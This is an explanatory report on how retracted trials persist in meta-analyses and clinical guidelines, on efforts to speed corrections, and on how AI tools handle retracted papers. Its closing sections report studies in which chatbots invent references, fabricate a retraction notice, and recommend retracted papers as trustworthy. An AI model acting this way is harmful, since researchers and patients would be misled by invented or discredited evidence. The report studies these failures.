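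Fanelli's team also recorded how meta-analyses handled these old retractions. In 82 of the 156 meta-analyses, the retracted paper was a candidate for pooling. Only 21 excluded it because of the retraction, and the same number excluded it for other reasons, such as overlapping data or missing information. Another 33 pooled it, and 7 probably did.

*The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2022) covered guidelines as well as systematic reviews, and found 86 that had used an already retracted trial as evidence. Of these, 77 carried no warning, though the retraction was typically more than two years old. None of the 77 had been corrected by October 2021. A letter to The BMJ cites the larger final version of the study, in which none of 127 had been corrected.

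Authors who published a review before the retraction rarely corrected it either. Kataoka and colleagues found corrected results in 6 of 130 such reviews. They did not test whether the conclusions would have changed, but VITALITY's figures suggest that most would not have.

### From the review to the guideline

Xu and colleagues classed a meta-analysis as substantially affected if both its direction and its significance changed, or if its direction reversed while it stayed significant. They found 218 of these, in 68 reviews. They then searched for English-language guideline documents that used evidence from those reviews and found 157. Only 89 were clinical practice guidelines in the narrow sense, and most of the rest were consensus or position statements.

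Their examples show that guidelines can differ in how much they depend on a review. One is a 2006 review that compared droperidol with granisetron, another drug for nausea after surgery. Its 19 trials gave a risk ratio for nausea of 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77), which favoured granisetron. Journals have since retracted 16 of those trials, presumably mostly Fujii's, and the remaining three give a risk ratio of 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33). A guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anesthesia cited the review in 2014 but based none of its advice on this result.

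The same guideline did describe the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, based on a large amount of clinical data and "valid meta-analyses". The 2006 review's comparison of droperidol with a placebo for dizziness lost all eight of its trials, but it was only a small part of that evidence, so its loss weakens the guideline's statement without overturning it.

In 2019 a Canadian guideline on unexplained infertility advised against using aromatase inhibitors alone, on the grounds that they have no advantage over an older drug, clomiphene. It cited a review that compared clomiphene with letrozole, an aromatase inhibitor, by the number of dominant follicles, the ones likely to release an egg. The pooled difference was −0.40 (−1.68 to 0.89). Removing one of the four trials, which had been retracted, changed it to 0.20 (0.17 to 0.23). This result falls in Xu's worst category because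 both direction and significance changed, but the new difference is only a fifth of a follicle. It doesn't directly measure any difference in pregnancies, and the guideline's advice could well still be right.

In The BMJ's *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, Na He, Suodi Zhai and Zhiling Zhang pointed out that one flawed trial may not affect a guideline panel's recommendation, because the panel also considers how certain the evidence is, what happened to other outcomes and what patients value. They suggested that future studies give more weight to outcomes such as death than to minor ones. They also warned that a changed guideline may not change treatment, since doctors often do not follow guidelines.

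Their letter also questions whether a single retracted trial distorts nine guidelines, a figure that readers of the VITALITY paper might reach by multiplying three reviews per trial by three guidelines per review. Xu's data do not support that figure. The team looked for guidelines only for the 68 worst-affected reviews and found 157, an average of 2.3 per review. Spread over all 847 reviews, that is about one guideline for every five reviews.

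Xu and colleagues give examples but do not count how many recommendations would change. Counting them would require reading each of the 157 documents and checking whether any recommendation loses its support without the altered result, much as Fu and Schneider's keystone test does for research papers.

Their search also missed some guidelines, including those that cite a retracted trial directly and those written in other languages. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched for direct references to retracted work of every kind, not only trials. They found 107 guidelines that cited publications retracted more than five years earlier. Of 42 sampled references marked in their data as citing already retracted work, only two were critical of the work and none mentioned the retraction. Most provided background or supported the guideline's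 claims and recommendations.

### Trials that no journal has retracted

Mol mainly criticised VITALITY for starting from retractions. He considers retracted trials a small part of the problem compared with the fabricated and fatally flawed trials that no journal has marked, and he cites estimates that 25% to 40% of randomised trials are too untrustworthy to use in a review. Those estimates may not apply to medicine as a whole, because at least one of the studies he cites examined trials submitted to a single journal, *Anaesthesia*.

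Mol also wrote that he and his students had flagged more than 100 of the 1,330 retracted trials. A trial's chance of being retracted therefore depends partly on whether its field has someone as persistent as Mol.

Avenell, Bolland and Grey, who had investigated Sato, described in their own response how journals had handled 172 trials by another group. They had reported serious concerns about these trials to all the journals involved in July 2019. More than five years later, journals had retracted only 22 of the 157 trials that the Web of Science covers. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the 135 unretracted ones 1,989 times. A study of retracted trials, like VITALITY, would miss about 87% of these citations. The concerns include patient numbers that contradict each other between reports, but they do not prove fabrication.

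Some trials contain bad data but are otherwise sound. Fanelli and colleagues describe a study by Garmendia and colleagues of one such trial, which tested apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The falsified data came from one site in China. Removing the whole trial changed 10 of 22 meta-analyses. But the trial's result was still positive and significant without any of its Chinese patients, so removing the whole trial overstates the effect of the falsification.

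The responses on The BMJ's website include no reply from Xu's team. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the contamination might be worse than their figures showed, since they probably missed some retracted trials and affected reviews. Several of them also wrote an accompanying opinion article that, according to one of the letters, told clinicians to stop relying on P values. The advice is reasonable, but it also weakens the study's own figure of 16%.

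Fabricated trials that haven't been retracted make the count of affected reviews too low, and they can also make a distorted meta-analysis seem unaffected when a retracted trial is removed. Suppose the invented example had two fabricated trials with the same result instead of one. The pooled risk ratio would be 0.71 (0.61 to 0.83). If a journal retracted one, removing it would give 0.79 (0.65 to 0.95). The direction and significance would be unchanged, so VITALITY's method would class the meta-analysis as unaffected on both measures, although the genuine trials alone give 1.01.

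## How quickly corrections spread, and what has been tried to speed them

Journals typically take around two years to retract a fabricated paper, and sometimes more than ten. Reviews and guidelines that relied on the paper then need correcting too, but most are never corrected. Official recommendations have concentrated on speeding up retraction, while the few experiments deal with what happens afterwards.

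### From publication to retraction

The usual figure of 2.4 years for retraction delay, which Wen takes from the Retraction Watch database, combines publishers with very different delays. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions from the same database and found median delays ranging from weeks at some publishers to years at others. A publisher that discovers a batch of fake papers and retracts them within months lowers the overall figure, even if nobody has become quicker at catching careful fraudsters.

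Fraudulent papers usually take longer to retract than papers with honest errors, though not in every field. The early figures in the table come from two studies cited in *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025). The others come from *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, *Retractions in Rheumatology* and *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*.

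| Papers | Misconduct | Honest error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two early studies | 28.4 to 39.6 months | 22.7 to 24.0 months |
| Brain and spinal tumours (median) | 28 months | 7 months |
| Rheumatology (median) | 18 months | 13 months |
| Nursing (mean) | 17 months | 28 months |

The tumour study shows the largest gap, but only 15 of its 582 papers were retracted for error. The gap in rheumatology is modest. The significance test there also included a third group of papers, retracted for other reasons after a median of five months, so it does not establish a difference between the misconduct and error groups.

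Nursing reverses the pattern because journals retracted 271 nursing papers in 2023, and 222 of them had been published only the year before. Rheumatology had a similar wave of 105 retractions that year, 74 of them from one publisher, Hindawi.

Misconduct is too broad a category to show how long fabrication goes uncorrected. Rheumatology journals acted sooner on plagiarism, ethical violations and doubtful peer review than on some other kinds of misconduct. An editor can find plagiarism by comparing two texts, but invented data may look normal until somebody notices a pattern across several papers. The median of 14 years for retracted trials by the most-retracted authors is a better guide for prolific fabricators such as Sato or Boldt.

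It is also hard to tell whether journals are retracting papers faster. Palmer reported in *Retractions occurring more quickly* that the average delay fell from 49.8 months before 2002 to 23.8 months afterwards. The researchers who produced those figures warned that some recent papers needing retraction might not have been discovered yet. A search in 2012 of papers from 2008 can find only the frauds exposed within four years, so the recent average will look too short. In rheumatology, the median delay was 21 months in the 2000s, 16 in the 2010s and 17 in 2020–2023, with no significant trend.

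### How much of the wait is the journal's

Some of the delay before a retraction occurs before anyone suspects the paper, but journals can also take a long time to act on a complaint. Xu and colleagues cite a median of 22.1 months between a complaint about a suspect trial and the journal's first correction.

Occasionally the public record shows both when a paper was challenged and when it was retracted. *האקדמיות בארה"ב* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026), an Israeli news report, describes a September 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports* that claimed an exploding asteroid had destroyed an ancient city near the Dead Sea. The journal published a critique of the paper's data analysis in 2022 but did not retract the paper until April 2025. For more than two years before the retraction, readers could find the objections only if they knew to look for a second article.

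Reformers have proposed deadlines. A UK parliamentary committee wanted publishers to take no more than two months over retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Retractions should not take longer than two months, says UK Parliament committee* (2023). The National Academies' report of November 2026 sets an outer limit of 25 weeks. Wen writes that the National Academies committee wants most reviews finished within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months, at least when the complaint concerns a single paper. COPE asks for a timely response but sets no timetable.

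A 25-week limit would be about 16 months shorter than the 22.1-month median, but the committee can only recommend it, so journals may not follow it. The research ethicist C. K. Gunsalus called the timetable sensible and useful, but she warned that some of the report's other advice repeats familiar norms that are hard to enforce.

A journal can also warn readers before it finishes its review. The National Academies recommend interim notices for this, and expressions of concern already serve that purpose. Publishers differ widely in how often they issue them. In Oppenlaender's data, SAGE had 467 expressions of concern and 1,217 retractions, while IEEE, an engineering society, had one expression of concern and 10,094 retractions. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases they handle, since a publisher that retracts thousands of conference papers together has less reason to issue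 a separate warning for each.

The National Academies delayed their own report from 19 to 24 November to correct its references. According to Blizovsky, the journal *Science* had found references that looked fabricated. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) instead says that some citations had the wrong first names for authors, but that all referred to genuine and relevant publications. Staff had added references while revising the report after peer review, and nobody repeated the citation check.

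If that account is right, the errors do not weaken the recommendations. According to the statement, an AI-detection tool did not flag the text, but this is weak evidence about how the errors arose because such tools can miss AI-written passages.

### Writing to the authors of affected reviews

Even a prompt retraction does not shorten the second delay. Avenell and colleagues tested whether it would help to tell review and guideline authors that they had relied on retracted trials. They found 88 systematic reviews and guidelines whose evidence included at least one of 27 retracted trials by Sato and his colleague Jun Iwamoto, and which gave no sign that their authors knew of the retractions.

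Before writing to anyone, the team judged how much each publication depended on the retracted trials. They expected that removing those trials would change the findings of 45 publications, 39 of them substantially. A substantial change meant a change in the direction of the effect, for example from a benefit to no effect.

They then randomised the publications both by whether the email went to the contact author alone or to as many as three authors, and by whether the journal's editor was copied in. Each email listed the retracted trials and included a copy of the review with those trials highlighted. The team wrote up to three times, a month apart, beginning in September 2020, and followed each publication for a year.

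Two of the 88 dropped out before the emails were sent, because a journal had already retracted one, a meta-analysis based entirely on retracted trials, and a Scottish guideline body had already updated the other. The results for the remaining 86 were poor.

| Outcome | Publications |
|---|---:|
| Any reply | 44 of 86 |
| Reply when the team wrote to one author | 18 of 45 |
| Reply when the team wrote to up to three authors | 26 of 41 |
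| Public correction within a year | 9 of 86 |
| Public correction where findings would probably change | 5 of 44 |
| Public correction for the rest | 4 of 42 |

Writing to more authors brought more replies (63% against 40%) but not detectably more corrections. Copying in the editor had no detectable effect on replies or corrections. There were only nine corrections in total, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

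The last two rows are the most worrying because authors whose findings would probably change were about as likely to publish a correction as authors whose findings would not. Of the 39 publications whose findings would probably change substantially, only four alerted their readers. Four of the authors who replied already knew about the retractions but had not said so publicly.

The nine corrections were three notices, five letters and one retraction. Five of the notices and letters had no link from the original review, so a reader who opened it would not have seen them.

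Emails went out about every publication in the email trial, so it cannot show how many authors would have acted without one. No one who replied mentioned already planning a correction. In a separate sample, authors corrected 8 of 148 reviews and guidelines after a trial they included was retracted, and Avenell's emails had prompted three of these corrections. The other five, about 3% of the sample, were unprompted, compared with a 10% correction rate in the email trial. The samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but the emails probably led to some additional corrections.

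All the retracted trials came from one research group, and most of the reviews concerned bones, falls or neurological disease. Authors in other fields might respond better, though there is no particular reason to expect it. The emails came from academics who knew the subject and contained more detail than an automatic alert could easily provide, so automatic alerts would be unlikely to do better.

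### A larger trial of automatic warnings

RetractoBot, an automated system built at the University of Oxford, emails a warning to anyone who has cited a retracted paper. It is meant to prevent further citations, which is easier than getting authors to correct a published review. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly assigned 7,958 retracted papers to have their citing authors warned and 7,963 to a control group for which no warnings were sent. The system delivered 246,749 emails in January and February 2024, or about 31 for each paper in the warning group.

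The researchers waited three months for manuscripts already in press to appear, then counted new citations over the following year. The warnings had no detectable effect on the mean citation rate, with a difference of −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.055 to 0.041).

Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question in the email, 80.6% had not known about any of the retractions the email listed. Most of those who sent substantive comments liked the project, so hostility to it does not explain the result.

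A better explanation may be that the warnings went to people who had already cited the paper and may have had no reason to cite it again. The next citation may come from someone who has just found the paper in a database. The trial counted everyone's citations of each paper, which would have diluted any effect on the people warned. The researchers also suggest that alerts in reference software may already be reaching authors in both groups. They plan to look again after a longer follow-up.

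Neither trial supports relying on emails alone. Avenell's team still favoured automated alerts as part of a wider system, since even a few extra corrections help readers and an automatic message costs almost nothing to send.

### Where a retraction gets lost

A correction can stall at the link between a paper and its retraction notice. In 2020, the investigators who had traced the falsified omega-3 trial through the literature tried to reach its retraction notice from database records. Only one of eight databases consistently led them to the full text. One paper cannot establish a general failure rate, but publishers had had twelve years since the retraction to fix the links.

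Labels on retracted papers seem to have improved. Of a set of medical papers retracted in 2008, 22% still had no retraction mark on the publisher's website or file three years later. *Integrity in Radiation Oncology Research* found that only 4 of 108 retracted papers had no indication of retraction, and that PubMed had failed to record 4 of the 108 retractions. The two samples come from different fields, which may explain part of the improvement.

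Better labels may not be enough to change what authors do. A study of 114 retracted papers in KoreaMed, a Korean medical index, found no significant reduction in later citations when the web page and file carried a label. Another study, of retracted papers on mental disorders, found that those without a freely accessible retraction notice were more likely to be cited. Neither study checked whether the citing authors relied on the paper or criticised it, so the effect of labels and notices remains fairly unclear.

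A label added to a paper today also won't appear in copies that readers have already downloaded. Crossref, which registers identifiers for scholarly papers, offers a partial solution called Crossmark, a button in the file that shows the paper's current status. The reader has to press it, and it works only if the publisher takes part and keeps the record up to date. In 2020 publishers still had to pay for the service, which limited its coverage.

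Medical journals' common guidelines make authors responsible for checking that their reference lists don't include retracted work, but journals have not systematically checked the lists themselves. In Avenell's sample, 10 of the 88 reviews and guidelines had used a trial that was already retracted or under an expression of concern when the authors submitted their manuscript. Two of the 88 appeared in journals that had themselves retracted one of the trials, in one case before publishing the review. Neither journal had corrected the review by the end of the study.

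The final obstacle is that often no one is clearly in charge of a published review. In replies to Avenell and colleagues, one editor did not think the review was his responsibility, and three authors said they lacked the resources to redo the analysis. For five publications, the authors considered the work too old to bother with, although other researchers were still citing four of the five in 2021. Four contact authors asked what they should do, and the team told them that no official guidance existed.

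Twelve authors replied that the retracted trials made little or no difference. They may often have been right, since many conclusions still hold after a trial is removed. But the team had predicted a substantial change for three of the twelve, and those authors gave no reasons for their answer. One contact author, whose guideline had been cited by 37 others, responded only by asking to be taken off the mailing list.

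### Systems that people have adopted but hardly tested

Most of the newer systems address the first of these failures by making retractions easier for software to find. Crossref acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and opened it to everyone. By May 2026 it contained more than 64,000 retractions, according to Retraction Watch. Oppenlaender's study shows that the database has made research easier, but that isn't evidence that it reduces the use of retracted papers.

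The database depends on publishers announcing retractions in a form that others can read. Price (2025), in *why retractions data could be a powerful tool for cleaning up science*, reports *Nature*'s view that publishers were still inconsistent about this and that the NISO standard agreed in 2024 "might help". The caution seems right, since a common format helps only if publishers send the retraction records.

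Zotero, EndNote and some other reference managers compare a researcher's library with the Retraction Watch data and display an alert when they find a match. This also covers papers that were downloaded before they were retracted, provided that the reference is in the library. The alert ought to be more useful than an email after publication because it arrives while the author can still remove the citation, but no trial comparable to RetractoBot's has tested this.

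Journals could run the same comparison on every manuscript they receive, but this would catch only retractions that have already happened. It would have flagged at most 10 of Avenell's 88 publications (11%) and roughly 38% of the reviews in the VITALITY study. Someone would have to repeat the check after publication to catch the rest.

Reviewers get similar advice. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research*, a study of Covid-19 papers, recommends checking every reference before submission and suggests that readers check again later. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* points out that librarians know how to search for retracted work and that review teams underuse them. Reviews with a librarian tend to be more reproducible, but this may be because careful teams are more likely to involve one.

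Avenell's team proposed that publishers put a visible warning on the front page of a published review as soon as a journal retracts a trial used in its analysis. The warning would stay until the review's authors had explained whether their conclusions still held. Cochrane's editorial notes work similarly, and one Cochrane group asks authors to revise an affected review within six weeks.

Unlike the emails in both trials, this approach does not depend on the author's cooperation. No one replied about half of the publications in Avenell's trial, but a publisher could have flagged every one of them. However, many sound reviews would carry a warning for a while, and readers might learn to ignore the flags if authors never resolved them. A publisher could test the approach by flagging a random half of its affected reviews first and comparing how soon authors corrected each half.

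### Screening trials before anyone retracts them

All these systems depend on a retraction, which may take years or never come. Reviewers can instead check each trial for signs of fabrication before they include it. In the usual quality assessments, reviewers judge whether the reported methods were sound but assume the report is truthful, so a fabricated trial can pass if it describes proper randomisation.

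Of the 88 reviews in Avenell's trial, 42 had formally assessed the quality of the retracted trials they used. Of 41 numerical scores, 35 were above the middle of the scale, and seven of those were the highest possible. None of the 88 recorded any doubt about whether the trials were genuine.

Several newer tools address that question. Xu and colleagues recommend the REAPPRAISED checklist, which covers the integrity of a publication, and a screening tool from Cochrane's pregnancy and childbirth group. Another tool, INSPECT-SR, is designed for people writing systematic reviews. Such tools could check for the signs that exposed Sato: improbably fast recruitment, treatment groups that did not look randomly assigned, results far better than anyone else's, and figures that were inconsistent between reports.

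Reviewers can evidently catch fraud this way, since those working on four reviews excluded Sato's trials before any were retracted. This does not show how well a standard tool would perform in ordinary use. To find out, researchers would need to have assessors apply it to a mix of sound and fabricated trials without knowing which were which, and then check whether the resulting reviews were more accurate.

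False alarms matter because most trials are presumably genuine. If 10 of 100 trials are fabricated, and a tool flags 80% of the fabricated ones and 10% of the honest ones, it flags eight fabricated trials and nine honest ones. A reviewer who excluded all 17 would remove most of the fraud, but would also discard more honest trials than fabricated ones. It would be better to ask the flagged trials' authors for their raw data, and to publish the pooled result both with and without the trials that remain in doubt.

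Such checks take time. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* argues for automating them and building them into the reviewing process to catch suspect trials before they enter a meta-analysis. Automation would make it practical to screen every trial and repeat the screening later, but false alarms would increase in proportion to the number of trials screened, and a person would still have to investigate each alarm.

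## What AI systems do with retracted papers

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to find and summarise papers, so a warning on a journal's website may help them only if the system passes it on. In most published tests, the systems often left the warning out. Tools that search the open web have done better in a few small trials, but nobody seems to have published a thorough test of the newest systems.

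### Two routes into an answer

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called its training data. It may repeat a retracted finding because that collection included the paper or something written about it. Many AI products also search the web or a database of papers when someone asks a question, then feed the results to the model. In both cases, the model may receive a retracted paper without its retraction notice.

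A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so they don't include later retractions. For earlier retractions, the notice is often a separate document, and the training data may include only the original paper. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) points out that authors also post copies on preprint servers and other websites. When a journal labels its own copy as retracted, those other copies do not change.

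A model can use search to learn of retractions made after its training cutoff, but only if the search index records the retraction and the software passes that record to the model. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a failure of the second step in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. The ordinary search page of the service scite marked a paper as retracted, but scite's AI assistant could still summarise a marked paper without a warning.

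### Retracted papers in training data

In October 2026, Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection contained about 12,200 of them, roughly one in three. In health and biology, the share was nearly half.

Gracia matched the papers by title and year. In an initial check, 25 of 30 matches were correct, which fell short of the standard set in advance. In a larger check, 145 of 150 were correct. For 115 of those 145 papers (79%, interval 72% to 85%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. If the same share holds for the rest, the collection contains around 9,700 retracted papers without any warning.

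Most of these papers are probably not fraudulent. The retraction notices cite fabricated or falsified data for only 7% of the matched papers, compared with 27% for errors or unreliable results and 22% for paper mills or manipulated peer review. Notices can be vague about misconduct, so 7% may be too low.

A paper's presence in the training data doesn't prove that a model learned its findings. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) wrote questions about 141 claims from 91 retracted papers in Dolma, the larger collection that includes peS2o. OLMo-3-7B, a small model trained on Dolma, answered about 86% correctly, but this figure is inflated because the team had used the same model to decide which questions to keep. A Llama model answered about 80% correctly. It may have learned from the same papers elsewhere or guessed some answers,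 since the questions included true-or-false and multiple-choice items.

The team then tried to remove the claims from the models by training them further on one set of questions, and tested them on differently worded questions about the same claims. One common method cut OLMo's score from 88% to 45% on the questions used for this training, but only from 85% to 78% on the reworded ones. Another method cut Llama's score on the reworded questions from 76% to 13%, but also cut its score on a general-knowledge test from 65% to 51%. A developer who learns of a retraction after training therefore can't reliably remove the paper's claims with the methods the team tried.

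### Whether a label helps

Gracia also tested whether models can tell a corrected text from the original, using European Union law rather than scientific papers. Official corrections to EU law replace specific wording. Gracia gave five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked them to choose the version that applies.

Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. The four larger models mostly chose whichever passage came second. When Gracia reversed the order, they chose the same version again for only 44 of 236 pairs.

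In another round, each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original text or the correction. The four larger models chose the correction 99% to 100% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

This is encouraging for tools that search, since they can put a label beside each paper they give the model. But the task was easy, because the label was in the prompt and the question was which version applied. A researcher who wants a summary of the evidence on a drug doesn't ask that question. The test also doesn't show whether labels in training data would work.

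One AI model, Claude, made nearly all the readings and judgements in Gracia's study, including the check for mentions of retractions. Further readings by the same model served as the control. A law student reviewed a few of the legal examples. The choices between two passages needed little interpretation, but the 79% figure depends more on Claude's reading.

### Asking chatbots about retracted papers

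The simplest way to audit a model is to ask it whether a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers to three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. Journals had retracted all the papers at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, and the papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media, so there was a good chance that the training data included news of the retractions.

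In 82% of cases, GPT OSS 120B answered that the paper had not been retracted. Gemma 3 27B gave this answer in 84% of cases and DeepSeek R1 70B in 88%. The models often gave as the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they relied only on the text they were given.

However, all three systems correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, when about 0.5 would be expected if their answers were unrelated. The training data of all three evidently included news of some retractions.

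Thelwall also tested the models on 34,070 papers that had not been retracted. Given the full text, the models made 55 false claims of retraction. Nearly half the replies were missing or in the wrong format, and about 0.1% of the readable ones were wrong. This low error rate is weak evidence that the models can recognize retractions, because a model that always answered "no" would make no false claims.

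When a researcher checking a reference list asks such a model whether a paper has been retracted, a "no" is almost useless. If one in 100 papers on the list has been retracted and the model misses 85% of retracted papers, a "no" lowers the chance that a paper has been retracted only from 1% to about 0.85%.

Even correct answers came with unreliable explanations. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper partly to fabricated data, but according to *Nature*'s notice, the paper did not accurately reflect where the materials came from or how the measurements were made. One false claim included an entire invented notice, supposedly from another journal, alleging that the authors had copied text and figures.

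Models can also misclassify papers based on an author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 experiment by Konradin Metze and colleagues, who gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers: 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, 50 of his that were still in good standing, and 32 by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Joachim Boldt's papers in good standing, but only about 4.5% of those by the other J. Boldts. It is reasonable to suspect any paper by Joachim Boldt, but that suspicion does not show whether a particular paper has been retracted.

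Two other studies from 2025 used models that are now well out of date. In one, *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and colleagues had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. Journals had retracted 173 of the papers, and the rest had attracted other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 papers received fairly high scores. Asking for an assessment is closer to ordinary use than asking directly about retraction, since most people who want a paper assessed don't already suspect a problem.

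Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, found more warnings. They asked questions whose correct answer was always a retracted paper, such as which study had concluded that a certain stem-cell product might help treat brain tumours. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of 93 answers, and mentioned the retraction in about 46 of those 74. Grok 3 mentioned it in 32 of the 69 answers that relied on retracted papers, although the study elsewhere gives the number of such answers as 53.

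DeepSeek-v3 used a retracted paper only once, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers, so its low use of retracted papers doesn't help the reader. An audit should therefore also test a system on papers in good standing. When Yao and colleagues asked DeepSeek about 20 such papers, it failed to identify any of them.

### Tools that search the literature

Offline models are the worst case because they cannot look up whether a paper has been retracted. Tools that search should do better, particularly since retraction data are easy to obtain. In Gracia's random sample of retracted papers, the free index OpenAlex had correctly flagged 392 of 397.

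In June 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus then added retraction data from several sources, including the Retraction Watch database, and cited only five of the papers when retested in August. The test was small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

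The largest comparison, *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, covered nine free tools in mid-2025 and used 15 retracted papers, ten of them among the most cited and five recently retracted. The reference list suggests that these included Wakefield's vaccine paper and the 2006 paper on Aβ*56. Each tool received five questions per paper, starting with a request for an overview of the topic and including a direct question about retraction.

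| Tool | All five answers correct | Retracted paper in a topic overview, without a warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemini | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Perplexity | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Consensus | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| ScienceOS | 0 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| SciSpace | 0 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

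The three tools sold specifically for research did worst, possibly because they rely on databases that are not updated often enough. With only 15 papers, small differences between the other tools mean little. Asking the same question twice sometimes changed the answer's rating, from about 3% of the time for ChatGPT 4 to 25% for Consensus.

The overview column is more relevant to a literature review but harder to interpret. A tool may leave out a retracted paper because it detected the retraction, because its database lacks the paper, or because it found better ones. As a control, the researchers tested how often the tools could find comparable papers, but they used newer versions of the tools, so the test does not establish why the tools left out retracted papers.

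Tay's trials were much smaller but show more clearly where the warnings came from. He used two retracted papers from 2020, a widely criticised study of academic mentoring and an almost unknown paper. OpenAI's and Gemini's Deep Research tools, which search the general web and write a report, flagged both retractions. For the little-known paper, they found a Retraction Watch post.

Ai2 Scholar QA flagged the famous paper but not the obscure one, probably because it found criticism of the famous paper in articles that cited it. Undermind flagged only the obscure paper. The record it used for that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title, while the record for the famous paper did not.

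Some tools filter out retracted papers, as Scopus AI did with the mentoring study. That protects people writing reviews, but it would frustrate someone studying the history of a fraud. Clearly labeling the paper as retracted in the answer would serve both groups.

AI systems can also miss retractions in uploaded files. Tay gave ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3 model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro a retracted paper and asked for a summary. Neither warned him about the retraction, even when the file had "RETRACTED" stamped across the page. He suggests that software should extract the paper's identifier from the file and look up its status, rather than rely on the model to detect the retraction.

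### Using the news of a retraction correctly

An AI system that finds a retraction notice still has to judge how the retraction affects conclusions that relied on the paper. Most of the meta-analyses in the VITALITY study reached the same conclusion without their retracted trials, so a system that dropped every conclusion linked to a retracted trial would often be wrong.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, found that models tend to overreact in this way. In one simple task, ten open-weight models had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. The researchers then withdrew the statement that candidate B had priority. When B also had the highest score, B was still the right choice, but accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7%. Accuracy was 93.1% when someone else had the highest score and the answer had to change.

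Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence helped less, adding about three percentage points on average across four sets of tasks. The tests used artificial puzzles and fairly small models, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would revise a medical review. They do show that an audit that counts only warnings could miss a second kind of error.

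### Whether the retracted paper changes the answer

The audits of chatbots and literature tools don't show that any answer would have been different without the retracted paper. A chatbot that cites a retracted drug trial may also have found the same conclusion in ten sound trials. A chatbot may also repeat a retracted paper's false finding without citing the paper, because it took the finding from a review, as later authors did with the falsified omega-3 trial. A filter that removed only the retracted paper would leave the review in place.

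Gracia made one comparison relevant to training data, again with legal texts. One of two closely related models had received extra training on a legal collection that included many uncorrected errors, but it did not favor the uncorrected wording more often than the other model did (53.0% against 54.6% of pairs). Both models were of an older type that fills in missing words, so the result may not apply to chatbots. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a model's mistakes come from a particular collection.

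The comparison would be easier for tools that search. An auditor could ask the same question several times with the retracted paper among the search results and several times without it, then see whether the conclusion changes. Experiments with planted false documents already use a similar method. For the runs without the paper, the auditor would also need to remove reviews that pooled its data, since its result could still reach the tool through them.

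### Whether research agents check without being asked

A research agent is an AI system that searches the literature, runs experiments or analyses, and writes up the results with little human direction. It may read hundreds of papers that no person on the project opens, so retractions may go unnoticed unless the agent checks for them without being asked.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that people who evaluate AI systems do not yet measure retraction status, and proposes including it in the systems' scores. Chauhan also estimates that an automated research pipeline could roughly double the literature's bias towards positive results, but this estimate is based on assumed multipliers, not on observations of any system.

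The most recent evidence about a leading product is anecdotal. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on whether soy labels affect taste. It recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink that its journal had retracted in 2017. When asked about a protein that regulates the immune system, ChatGPT recommended a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use, although its journal had retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data.

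These requests were for trustworthy sources, which should have been enough reason to check for retractions. Two examples can't establish a failure rate, though, and people are more likely to publish a failure than a correct warning. Tay's successes with Deep Research are equally limited evidence, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved.

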